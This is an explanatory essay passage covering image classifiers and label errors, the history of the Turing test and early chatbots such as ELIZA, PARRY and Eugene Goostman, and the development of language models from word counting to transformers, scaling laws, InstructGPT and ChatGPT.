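In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers use to check their classifiers, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. In 4,150 pictures the label named something that was absent or not quite what the picture showed, and another 1,886 contained nothing from ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories. Russakovsky's team had found only five errors in 1,500 test pictures. Much of the gap is probably due to the new study's stricter standards. For example, the team changed one label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

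If the contest's hidden labels were this bad, an error of 2.25% would be suspicious, because the winner's five guesses would have included a wrong official label on at least a tenth of all the pictures. A classifier can do this if the people who labelled the training pictures made the same kinds of mistake and it learned to repeat them. The new labels support this explanation. EVA-02, the best classifier in the study, was right on 91.4% of the pictures overall but on only about a third of those whose old label was wrong.

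The usual reply is that wrong labels count against people and machines alike and hardly affect comparisons between classifiers. The second claim holds for the strongest classifiers. EVA-02's score changed by 0.05 points under the new labels, and it stayed in first place.

### Texture, background and odd photographs

A more serious objection is that a network may give the right answer for the wrong reason. In what researchers call shortcut learning, the network relies on a clue that accompanies the right answer in the training pictures but is not what people mean by the category. The classifier that sorted Asirra's photographs by file size was an extreme case.

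In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues in Tübingen made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the outline 96% of the time. A ResNet trained on ImageNet chose the one that matched the texture 78% of the time, and classified the cat as an elephant. The same year Sara Beery and colleagues at Caltech showed that a classifier could recognise cows in meadows but miss them on a beach.

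Geirhos's group repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A network of the same design trained on these pictures learned to classify by shape in 81% of cases. The earlier reliance on texture came from the training pictures rather than the method, since fur is a good clue to cats in ordinary photographs.

Recent classifiers still rely on an object's surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cut out each labelled object and showed it without the rest of the picture. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, while that of Gemma 4, Google's chatbot-style model, fell only from 75.4% to 59.7%. The test exaggerates this reliance somewhat, because many of the cut-out objects are so small that a person would struggle with them too.

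Scores also fell on deliberately unusual photographs. In 2019 researchers at MIT and IBM asked people to photograph household objects from odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its back. On this set, ObjectNet, classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Even on a new set that another group collected to be as much like ImageNet as possible, they scored 11 to 14 points lower.

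Volkov and colleagues found that some of these sets have worse labels than ImageNet. They took pictures that two very different models classified the same way and counted how often the official label was different. From this they estimated that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures they used, about 2%, are mislabelled, which explains very little of a 40-point drop. The estimate is rough, since both models could misclassify a strange enough photograph in the same way.

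### Pictures with captions

A different kind of training helped most with unusual photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, learned from 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it, so no one had to sort them into categories. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts the networks on large batches of pictures and captions, so that the list for each picture moves closer to the list for its own caption and away from the lists for all the other captions in the batch.

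To tell a cat from a dog, the program compares the photo with the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". Suppose the similarity is 0.27 for the cat and 0.24 for the dog. CLIP multiplies these by 100 and converts them into probabilities:

P(cat) = e^27 / (e^27 + e^24) = 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 95%

To use CLIP with different categories, someone only has to write different texts. Without any training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP's first answer was right for 76.2% of ImageNet pictures, the same as a ResNet that had trained on those labels. CLIP did much better than the ResNet on ObjectNet, with 72.3% against 32.6%, and on sketches, with 60.2% against 25.2%. Much of the ResNet's weakness on unusual pictures therefore came from the narrow range of ImageNet's photographs.

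CLIP also took a shortcut, which was to read text in the picture. When OpenAI's researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with almost complete certainty. Reading usually helps, though. In the 2026 relabelling, models trained on pictures paired with text scored 6 to 16 points above their average on objects that a person could identify only by reading something in the picture.

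### Showing a photograph to a chatbot

Chatbots began to accept photographs widely in 2023, when OpenAI added the feature to ChatGPT. An image network, often one trained like CLIP, cuts the picture into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers in the form the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then answers as it would after any other input. A person can now ask any of the major chatbots whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, what breed it is, or why it looks unhappy.

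Chatbots are still less accurate than specialised classifiers at naming things from a fixed list. On the corrected ImageNet labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 77.6% of pictures correctly, and the open models Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 classified 77.0% and 74.9%, compared with 91.4% for the classifier EVA-02. The corrected labels raised the chatbots' scores by 5 to 6 points, because the chatbots had never learned the old labels' mistakes, but this closed only part of the gap. The chatbots' accuracy fell less on toys, drawings and other stylised versions of things, where GPT-5.4 lost about 2 points and one older classifier lost almost 10.

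People find the same pictures hard. Volkov's group gave its trained annotators difficult pictures on which they and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had disagreed. The annotators accepted the model's answer, at least in part, in about half the cases. In the other half, they were right and the model was wrong. The group concluded that a chatbot now labels pictures better than untrained people do, and that a trained person working with a chatbot does better than either alone.

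Chatbots can also describe the usual version of a thing instead of the one in the picture. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg, and asked the leading models of that spring to count features such as the legs. The models usually answered that the dog had four. Across animals, logos, chessboards and other subjects, they were right about 17% of the time.

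## What did Turing propose, and how did early chatbots do?

When Alan Turing proposed his conversation test, the world had only a handful of electronic computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" and then set it aside. Answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he proposed a game instead.

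### The imitation game

In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. The term "Turing test" now usually refers to something like this version. A judge chats with a hidden person and a hidden machine at once, then says which is the person. Researchers call this the three-party Turing test. In the simpler two-party test, the judge chats with one hidden partner and says whether it is a person or a machine.

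Typing hides the machine's body and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant to thinking, but lets the judge ask about almost anything. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, finds the checkmate, and after about 30 seconds gives the sum as 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing did not mention the slip, but he later explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

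Turing conceded that his test might be weighted too heavily against the machine. His arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a computer, and a machine might likewise think, but too differently from a person to pass for one. So a machine that failed the test might still be intelligent, though passing would be evidence of intelligence.

Turing was at first content with chess as a test of machine intelligence, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025). His critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, were not impressed by a game with fixed rules. They regarded language as the real mark of thought, and Turing took up their challenge.

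### The objections Turing answered

The longest part of the paper answers nine objections to the idea that machines could think. Turing spent little time on the first two. To the objection that machines cannot think because God gave souls only to people, he replied that an all-powerful God could give a soul to a machine. He thought people who hoped machines would never think, because the consequences would be dreadful, needed consolation more than a rebuttal.

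A more serious objection came from mathematics. Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem and a related result of Turing's own imply that every computer will fail to answer some yes-or-no questions correctly. Some people took this as proof that the human mind is superior. Turing replied that nobody had shown the mind to be free of such limits, and that answering a question one machine can't doesn't make a person superior to all machines.

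Jefferson had argued that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people politely assume everyone does. He imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and it answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, and it replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such a machine an "easy contrivance". Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block later disputed that good answers are enough to show that a machine thinks.

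Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out the consequences of his own instructions. He added that a machine could learn, and its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it.

Other critics said machines would never do things such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought they were generalising from the simple machines they had seen. He also answered arguments that the nervous system does not work in separate steps and that no set of rules covers everything a person does. The last objection was that people might be telepathic. Turing found this quite strong, since he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he suggested putting the players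 in a "telepathy-proof room".

### The prediction for 2000

Turing also made a forecast that many people have confused with the test. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with about 10^9 binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

The well-known 30% "pass mark" comes from this forecast, since an interrogator who is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the figure is part of the forecast, not the test. The test compares the machine with a man playing the same game, and Turing gave no number for how often the man would succeed.

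Researchers now usually report the win rate, the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the person. A judge who can't tell the machine from the person picks the machine about half the time. At a win rate of 30%, judges are still right 70% of the time.

Turing expected programming to be the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion digits, if nothing "went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. People instead wrote all the rules of the early chatbots by hand.

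### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the best-known early chatbot. It works from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each (Weizenbaum, 1966).

Suppose someone types "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right, finds the keyword "you", and tries the templates stored with that word until one fits. The matching template is any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", which splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule puts "What makes you think I" before the third part and "you" after it, so ELIZA types "What makes you think I hate you". The third part could be anything, so "It seems that you outrank me" would get "What makes you think I outrank you".

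ELIZA responds to the highest-ranking keyword it finds. If it finds none, it types an all-purpose remark or returns to something the user said earlier. In Weizenbaum's published sample, a woman says near the start, "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The question seems insightful, but ELIZA was reusing her earlier statement because it had no rule for "Bullies".

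Weizenbaum's main script imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them. Unlike most people in a conversation, a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought users felt understood because they similarly credited their partner with knowledge and insight.

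Users also confided in ELIZA. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote Weizenbaum's recollection that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. She knew it was a machine, so her request showed trust rather than mistaken identity. But Weizenbaum also reported in his 1966 paper that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, in a passage reproduced in Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024). Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see more understanding in a program's words than is there.

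The evidence from the 1960s is mostly anecdotal. Weizenbaum did not report how many people were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Berry and Ciston describe earlier versions of his sample conversation in the MIT archives, which suggest that he tidied it before publication. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret what a computer types. Weizenbaum outlined such experiments but never published any. The original code was missing until 2021, when Shrager and an MIT archivist found it among Weizenbaum's papers, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025).

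*A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, gives a story from Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. In the story, a vice-president of the firm came in one Saturday morning and typed to a version of ELIZA, thinking he was typing to Bobrow. Its evasive questions annoyed him so much that he telephoned Bobrow to complain. But the vice-president had no reason to suspect a machine, whereas Turing's interrogator knows that one of the players is a machine and can ask questions to expose it.

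### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, created PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. In its stronger version, the patient believed that the Mafia was after him. The program searched each sentence for signs of hostility, such as an insult or a threat, and kept a score for each of fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made sentence to suit the topic and the current scores. If anger was high and fear moderate, it might reply "Do you know what you are doing?"

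Colby tested whether experts could tell PARRY from a real patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a patient by teletype, without knowing that one of them was a program. The researchers then sent transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two patients was a computer, and asked which. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*, report that 21 of the 41 who replied were right. Of 67 computer scientists who judged the same transcripts, 32 were right, so both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing.

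These judges could only read the interviews, though, and the psychiatrists who asked the questions had not been trying to detect a program. Colby and Hilf wrote that the program would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves. Paranoid patients also often change the subject or give answers that don't fit, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a model of an autistic child who never responds, which could run on an ordinary typewriter without a computer.

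### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, began paying for a yearly contest. He offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, and a smaller prize each year for the program that seemed most human. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was a referee at the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November, and describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

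The organisers knew that no program could pass Turing's test, so they made it easier. Each program or person discussed one topic, and the judges had to stick to it and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges, recruited from the public through a newspaper advertisement, each chatted with six programs and two people for about seven minutes apiece. The organisers had planned for four people and about fifteen minutes, but some of the rented computers did not work. The judges ranked the eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

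The two people had the best average ranks. Still, five of the ten judges rated the top program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Across all six programs, judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 cases, or 13%. Three judges thought Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about him.

Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so his program's nonsense still fit the topic. Much of the rest of its output used ELIZA's method. For example, when one judge said he was ready for some fun and asked for a joke, the program asked why he needed to tell it that he was ready for some fun. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back word for word, but the rule against trickery did not allow this.

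Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win under those rules, but blamed the contest for rewarding tricks. He compared it to a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. If someone had to win every year, the prize would go to whoever had the biggest springs on his shoes, and never to the people doing the slow work on anatomy and aerodynamics that flight needed. He wanted the money to go to promising discoveries instead.

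Loebner answered that he had wanted to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for forty years without running it. The organisers dropped the limits on topics and trick questions in 1995, and Loebner (2003), in a letter to the magazine Salon, challenged his critics to explain how the contest still differed from Turing's game. Dropping the limits addressed the complaint about the rules, but not Shieber's other point, that a yearly prize favours whatever trick works that year.

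Few AI researchers came to support the Loebner Prize. In 1995 Marvin Minsky called it a "stupid prize" and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to end it. Loebner replied that the contest would end when a program won the top prize, so he announced that Minsky was now a co-sponsor. After the prize committee resigned as a group, Loebner added a rule that the winner of the top prize must handle sound and pictures, as he recalled in an email, *Re: Turing Test question* (2001).

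Loebner died in 2016. A British AI society that had taken over the contest replaced the judges with a public vote in 2019. Mitsuku, a chatbot by Steve Worswick that relied mainly on hand-written rules, won that year for the fifth time. The society has not held the contest since, and nobody ever won the $100,000 prize.

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges compared programs with hidden people in five-minute conversations. Ten of them, or 33%, took a program called Eugene Goostman for the person. Its programmers, led by Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

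Most AI researchers who commented disagreed, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the claim "complete nonsense". The organisers had taken their 30% pass mark from Turing's forecast, and two-thirds of the judges had still identified the machine correctly. The character, like PARRY's paranoia and Weintraub's whimsy, also provided an excuse for the program's failures, because a boy writing in a foreign language can make mistakes, know little and change the subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4" and suggested three.

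The result was not even good evidence of a 30% win rate. A program that fools a quarter of all judges will fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) included a version of ELIZA, a program from 1966, in a three-party test of modern systems, and it won 23% of its 133 games. Since such an old program came this close to 30%, reaching that mark is weak evidence of conversational ability.

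### Too easy or too hard?

In a 1995 talk, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the whole idea of the test, arguing that it was a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when judges cannot tell it from a human, which may happen because the machine is good or because the judges ask poor questions. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to deal with this problem. If judges usually spot ELIZA, they are at least paying attention, so their failure to spot another program is stronger evidence that the program is good.

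Expert judges would be harder to fool, but Turing had a reason for preferring average ones. In a 1948 report he wrote that people see little intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict, and Gonçalves concludes that Turing expected experts to be biased against the machine. Gonçalves also argues that Hayes and Ford misread Turing's paper proposing the test as a plan for a practical contest when it was a thought experiment. That defence of Turing does not cover the organisers of the Loebner Prize or the 2014 event, who did run practical contests.

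Other critics thought the test too hard. The human witness only has to be honest, while the machine has to invent a childhood, hide its skill at arithmetic, and lie if the judge asks whether it is a computer, so an intelligent machine that was bad at lying would fail. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French compared the test to one for flight on an island where the only flying things are seagulls. If the islanders counted something as flying only when they couldn't tell it from a seagull on radar, aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail.

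French also described questions that he thought would expose any machine. A judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. People have never heard these words, but they tend to give similar answers because of what the sounds remind them of. A judge could collect people's answers beforehand and compare them with the machine's. French believed that nobody could write down all the associations behind these answers, and that a machine would have to experience the world as people do to acquire them.

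Whether the test is too easy or too hard depends largely on who the judge is and how long the questioning lasts. Turing specified average interrogators and five minutes only in his forecast, not in the test itself. The judges in Boston and London were untrained and the chats were short, which favours the machine. French imagined a judge who knows what to look for and prepares questions in advance, and no program of the time could have lasted long against such a judge.

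## How did programs learn to hold a conversation?

French was probably right that nobody could write down all the associations people have with words. The programs that eventually held open conversations instead picked up many of these associations by learning to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

### Counting which word comes next

The simplest way to predict the next word is to count. Suppose a program has only three sentences to learn from:

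- The dog chased the cat.
- The cat chased the mouse.
- The cat climbed the tree.

The word "the" occurs six times. "Cat" follows it three times, and "dog", "mouse" and "tree" follow it once each. After "the", the program gives "cat" a probability of 3/6, or 50%, and each of the others 1/6, or about 17%. After "cat", it gives "chased", "climbed" and the end of the sentence 1/3 each. To write, it picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

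This program has a 1 in 36 chance of writing "The dog chased the tree". It may also write "The cat climbed the cat chased the mouse". Every pair of neighbouring words in that sentence comes from the examples, but the program uses only the last word to choose the next one. When it reaches the second "the", it has no record that a cat is climbing something.

Using the last two words would prevent this mistake, because only "tree" ever follows "climbed the". But longer sequences are rarer. A vocabulary of 17,000 words allows about 4.9 trillion three-word sequences, so even a collection of many millions of words contains only a tiny share of the sensible ones. Pure counting gives the rest a probability of zero. For instance, it makes "The dog climbed the tree" impossible, because "climbed" never follows "dog" in the examples. Programmers got around this by using shorter sequences whenever a longer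 one was missing, so most predictions depended on only one or two words.

### Words as lists of numbers

A person who has read that a cat climbed a tree can imagine a dog doing it, because cats and dogs are similar. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) described a neural network that learned such similarities from text. They gave each word a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which started out random. The network used the lists for the last few words to calculate how likely each word in the vocabulary was to come next. Training adjusted both the network and the lists to make the actual next word more probable. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", ended up with similar lists, so a sentence about a cat also taught the network something about dogs.

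The Montreal group compared its network with the best counting programs using a measure called perplexity. A program with a perplexity of 300 predicts the next word as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 300 equally likely words. On a mixed collection of English texts, the best counting program scored 312 and the best network 268. Averaging a network's predictions with those of a counting program lowered the score to 252. Using the previous four words instead of two helped the network but hardly helped the counting programs.

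Training was slow, though. Five passes through 14 million words of news took about three weeks on 40 processors. The network still used a fixed number of preceding words, at most five, so it ignored anything earlier.

Recurrent networks removed the fixed limit. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which is another list of numbers. Each new word changes the summary, and the network predicts the next word from it. In principle the summary can hold information from hundreds of words back, but in practice each update tends to overwrite part of it. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, uses the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To connect "bank" with "river", a recurrent network has to carry information through every word in between, which gets harder to learn as the number of steps grows. The network also has to finish each word before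 starting the next, so it makes poor use of graphics processors, the chips behind AlexNet, which are fast only when they can do many calculations at once.

### Attention

Uszkoreit was one of eight researchers, most of them at Google, who designed a network called the transformer to avoid both problems. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the network, which the team built for translation. It replaces the running summary with a calculation called attention, which passes information directly from any word to any other. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and the new idea was to rely on it alone.

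To continue the sentence "The cat ignored the mice because it" sensibly, a program has to connect "it" with "cat". Attention does this in four steps.

1. The network turns each word's list of numbers into three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents what kind of word would be relevant, the key represents what kind of word this is, and the value holds the information to pass on.
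2. It compares the query of "it" with the key of every word so far, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. A high total means a good match.
3. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 100%, using the same formula with powers of e that CLIP uses to choose between captions.
4. It multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds them all together. The total becomes part of a new list of numbers for "it".

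Real queries and keys have dozens of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number in a key is 1 for a noun, and the second is 1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one. The query for "it" is (2, 1), which matches singular nouns best.

| Word | Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 72% |
| mice | (1, −1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 | 10% |
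| each of the other five words | (0, 0) | 0 | about 4% |

If one number in the values is 10 for a cat, −10 for a mouse and 0 for the other words, the total for "it" is 0.72 × 10 − 0.10 × 10 = 6.2. The list for "it" now describes something much more like a cat than a mouse, so the network can give "was" a higher probability than "were", and after that "sleepy" a higher one than "squeaking". In a real network, training sets these numbers, and they rarely have such tidy meanings. (The original transformer also divides the scores by a constant before the third step, which keeps training stable.)

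A transformer does several of these calculations, called "heads", side by side. Each has its own queries, keys and values, so one can link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their objects. The first transformer had two halves, one for reading the original sentence and one for writing the translation. Each half had six layers, with eight heads in each layer. When Vaswani and colleagues examined a trained network, they found two heads that seemed to connect the word "its" to the right noun. Uszkoreit describes a similar test with two sentences in which "it" meant an animal in one and a street in the other. The French nouns for these have different genders, so a translator has to know which is meant. One head gave more weight to the right noun in each case, and the transformer translated both sentences correctly.

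Attention alone ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The designers added numbers to each word's list to mark its position. They also blocked the half that writes from giving weight to later words, since during training it could otherwise copy the word it was supposed to predict.

Because the transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, it makes full use of graphics processors. Its largest version trained for three and a half days on eight of them and translated English into French better than any earlier single network, with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous best. However, the number of comparisons it makes between words grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

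### Making the models bigger

OpenAI kept only the half of the transformer that generates text, and trained it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary writing. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was trained on about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, roughly 7 billion words in all. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or some 200 billion words.

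OpenAI had a good reason to expect that such a large model would be better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen. The error on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 10%, the error is 2.3, and if p is 20%, it is 1.6. With enough training text, the average error followed a simple formula:

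error = (8.8 × 10^13 / number of parameters)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the error by 0.95. For a model of GPT-2's size, the formula gives an error of 2.3, the same as if the model always gave the right token a probability of 10%. For one of GPT-3's size, it gives 1.6, equivalent to a probability of 20%. The GPT-3 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest models in the study were about the size of GPT-2.

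The error also fell smoothly as the training text and computing grew, provided that nothing else held the model back. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind concluded instead that the text should grow as fast as the model. The smooth curves have held up. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found approximately the same pattern in a newly trained set of next-word predictors.

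By the 2020 figures, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing (2^20). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-length account of the theory, adds a floor that the error can't fall below, since nobody can predict every word a person will write. But a small fall in the average error can matter a lot. Even a small model correctly predicts many tokens, like the "of" in "the capital of Peru". Much of the remaining error comes from tokens like "Lima" after "the capital of Peru is", which a model can predict well only if it has learned that fact.

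### From predictor to assistant

GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs, but it was awkward in conversation. OpenAI gave it the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." It replied with a list of similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old (reproduced in slides from Linköping University). This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like that on a web page may well come from a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess the pattern as if the text came from "a random webpage".

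Users could partly get around this by writing a prompt that looked like the start of a document containing the answer, such as a few questions, each followed by a good reply. OpenAI's longer-lasting solution was to train GPT-3 further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps in this training and calls the resulting model InstructGPT.

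First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests. They had made up most of the requests themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these answers by the usual next-word method. Training on examples of requests and good responses is now called instruction tuning.

Second, the model wrote between four and nine answers to each of many requests, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. It is much quicker to rank answers than to write them, and ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores work like Elo ratings:

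chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A's score is one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

Third, the language model was trained on about 31,000 more requests. The reward model scored each answer, so no person had to read them, and training made high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the model could move from the version produced in the first step. Without it, the model could have learned to give strange answers that the reward model scored highly but people would have disliked.

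The researchers then had people compare the models' answers to requests from customers whose requests had not been used in training. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many.

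Most of these raters had helped to produce the training data, so they might have been rewarding their own taste. But contractors who had not taken part in the training had much the same preferences. The requests also came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results hardly changed, however, with requests that customers had written for GPT-3.

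The small model won because it did what people asked, and there is little reason to think it knew more. It did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than an untuned model of the same size. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. InstructGPT could also give long, hedging answers to simple questions, and *OpenAI's Alignment Plans* reports that some customers found it significantly less creative than the untuned models.

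### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, except that contractors also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Each time someone sends a message, the program gives the model the entire conversation so far, with markers showing who wrote what. The model then predicts the assistant's next message, one token at a time. ELIZA could only bring back a remark it had stored, but attention lets a language model use anything said earlier, up to a maximum length. That maximum was 1,024 tokens, about 700 words, for GPT-2, and is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more for the leading chatbots of 2026.

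ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Willison (2025) covered in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all of the company's products, equal to about one in seven people worldwide.

### Why chatbots don't sound like ordinary people

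The people who rank answers tend to favour complete, polite and well-organised ones. People chatting with each other are often brief, careless or uninterested, so training a model to be a good assistant makes it sound less like an ordinary person.

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) tested this on two open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each in an untuned version and one tuned to follow instructions. Both versions continued the same opening passages, and two commercial programs estimated whether a person had written the results. The programs rated the untuned models' writing as much more human. Further training on ordinary web pages closed much of this gap, so the tuned models could still write more like people.

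The detectors may have learned mainly from chatbots' writing, and so may partly be recognising an assistant's style. But studies that simply count features of the text support the same conclusion. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that an untuned model was the closest to human writing overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which tuned models used clauses such as "smiling at the thought" two to five times as often as people did. OpenAI's GPT-4o used "palpable" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did.

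Instruction tuning doesn't explain every difference between how models and people converse. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), sixteen models replied to remarks from real conversations, and all of them, tuned or not, reused more of the other speaker's words than the original human replies did.

How well a chatbot imitates a person's writing depends partly on how the user asks. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) had models write social media posts and trained another program to tell those posts from real ones. Showing the models examples of a person's own writing made their posts harder to detect. Describing the person to the models helped less, and sometimes made the posts easier to detect.

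Even then, some of the model's own style remains. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six models on imitating particular authors' reviews, and each model's reviews had a recognisable style of their own. Four of the six, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were clearly further from the human authors' style than the other two. Both studies used software to find these differences, and a person in a short chat may not notice them.

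## Have chatbots passed the Turing test?

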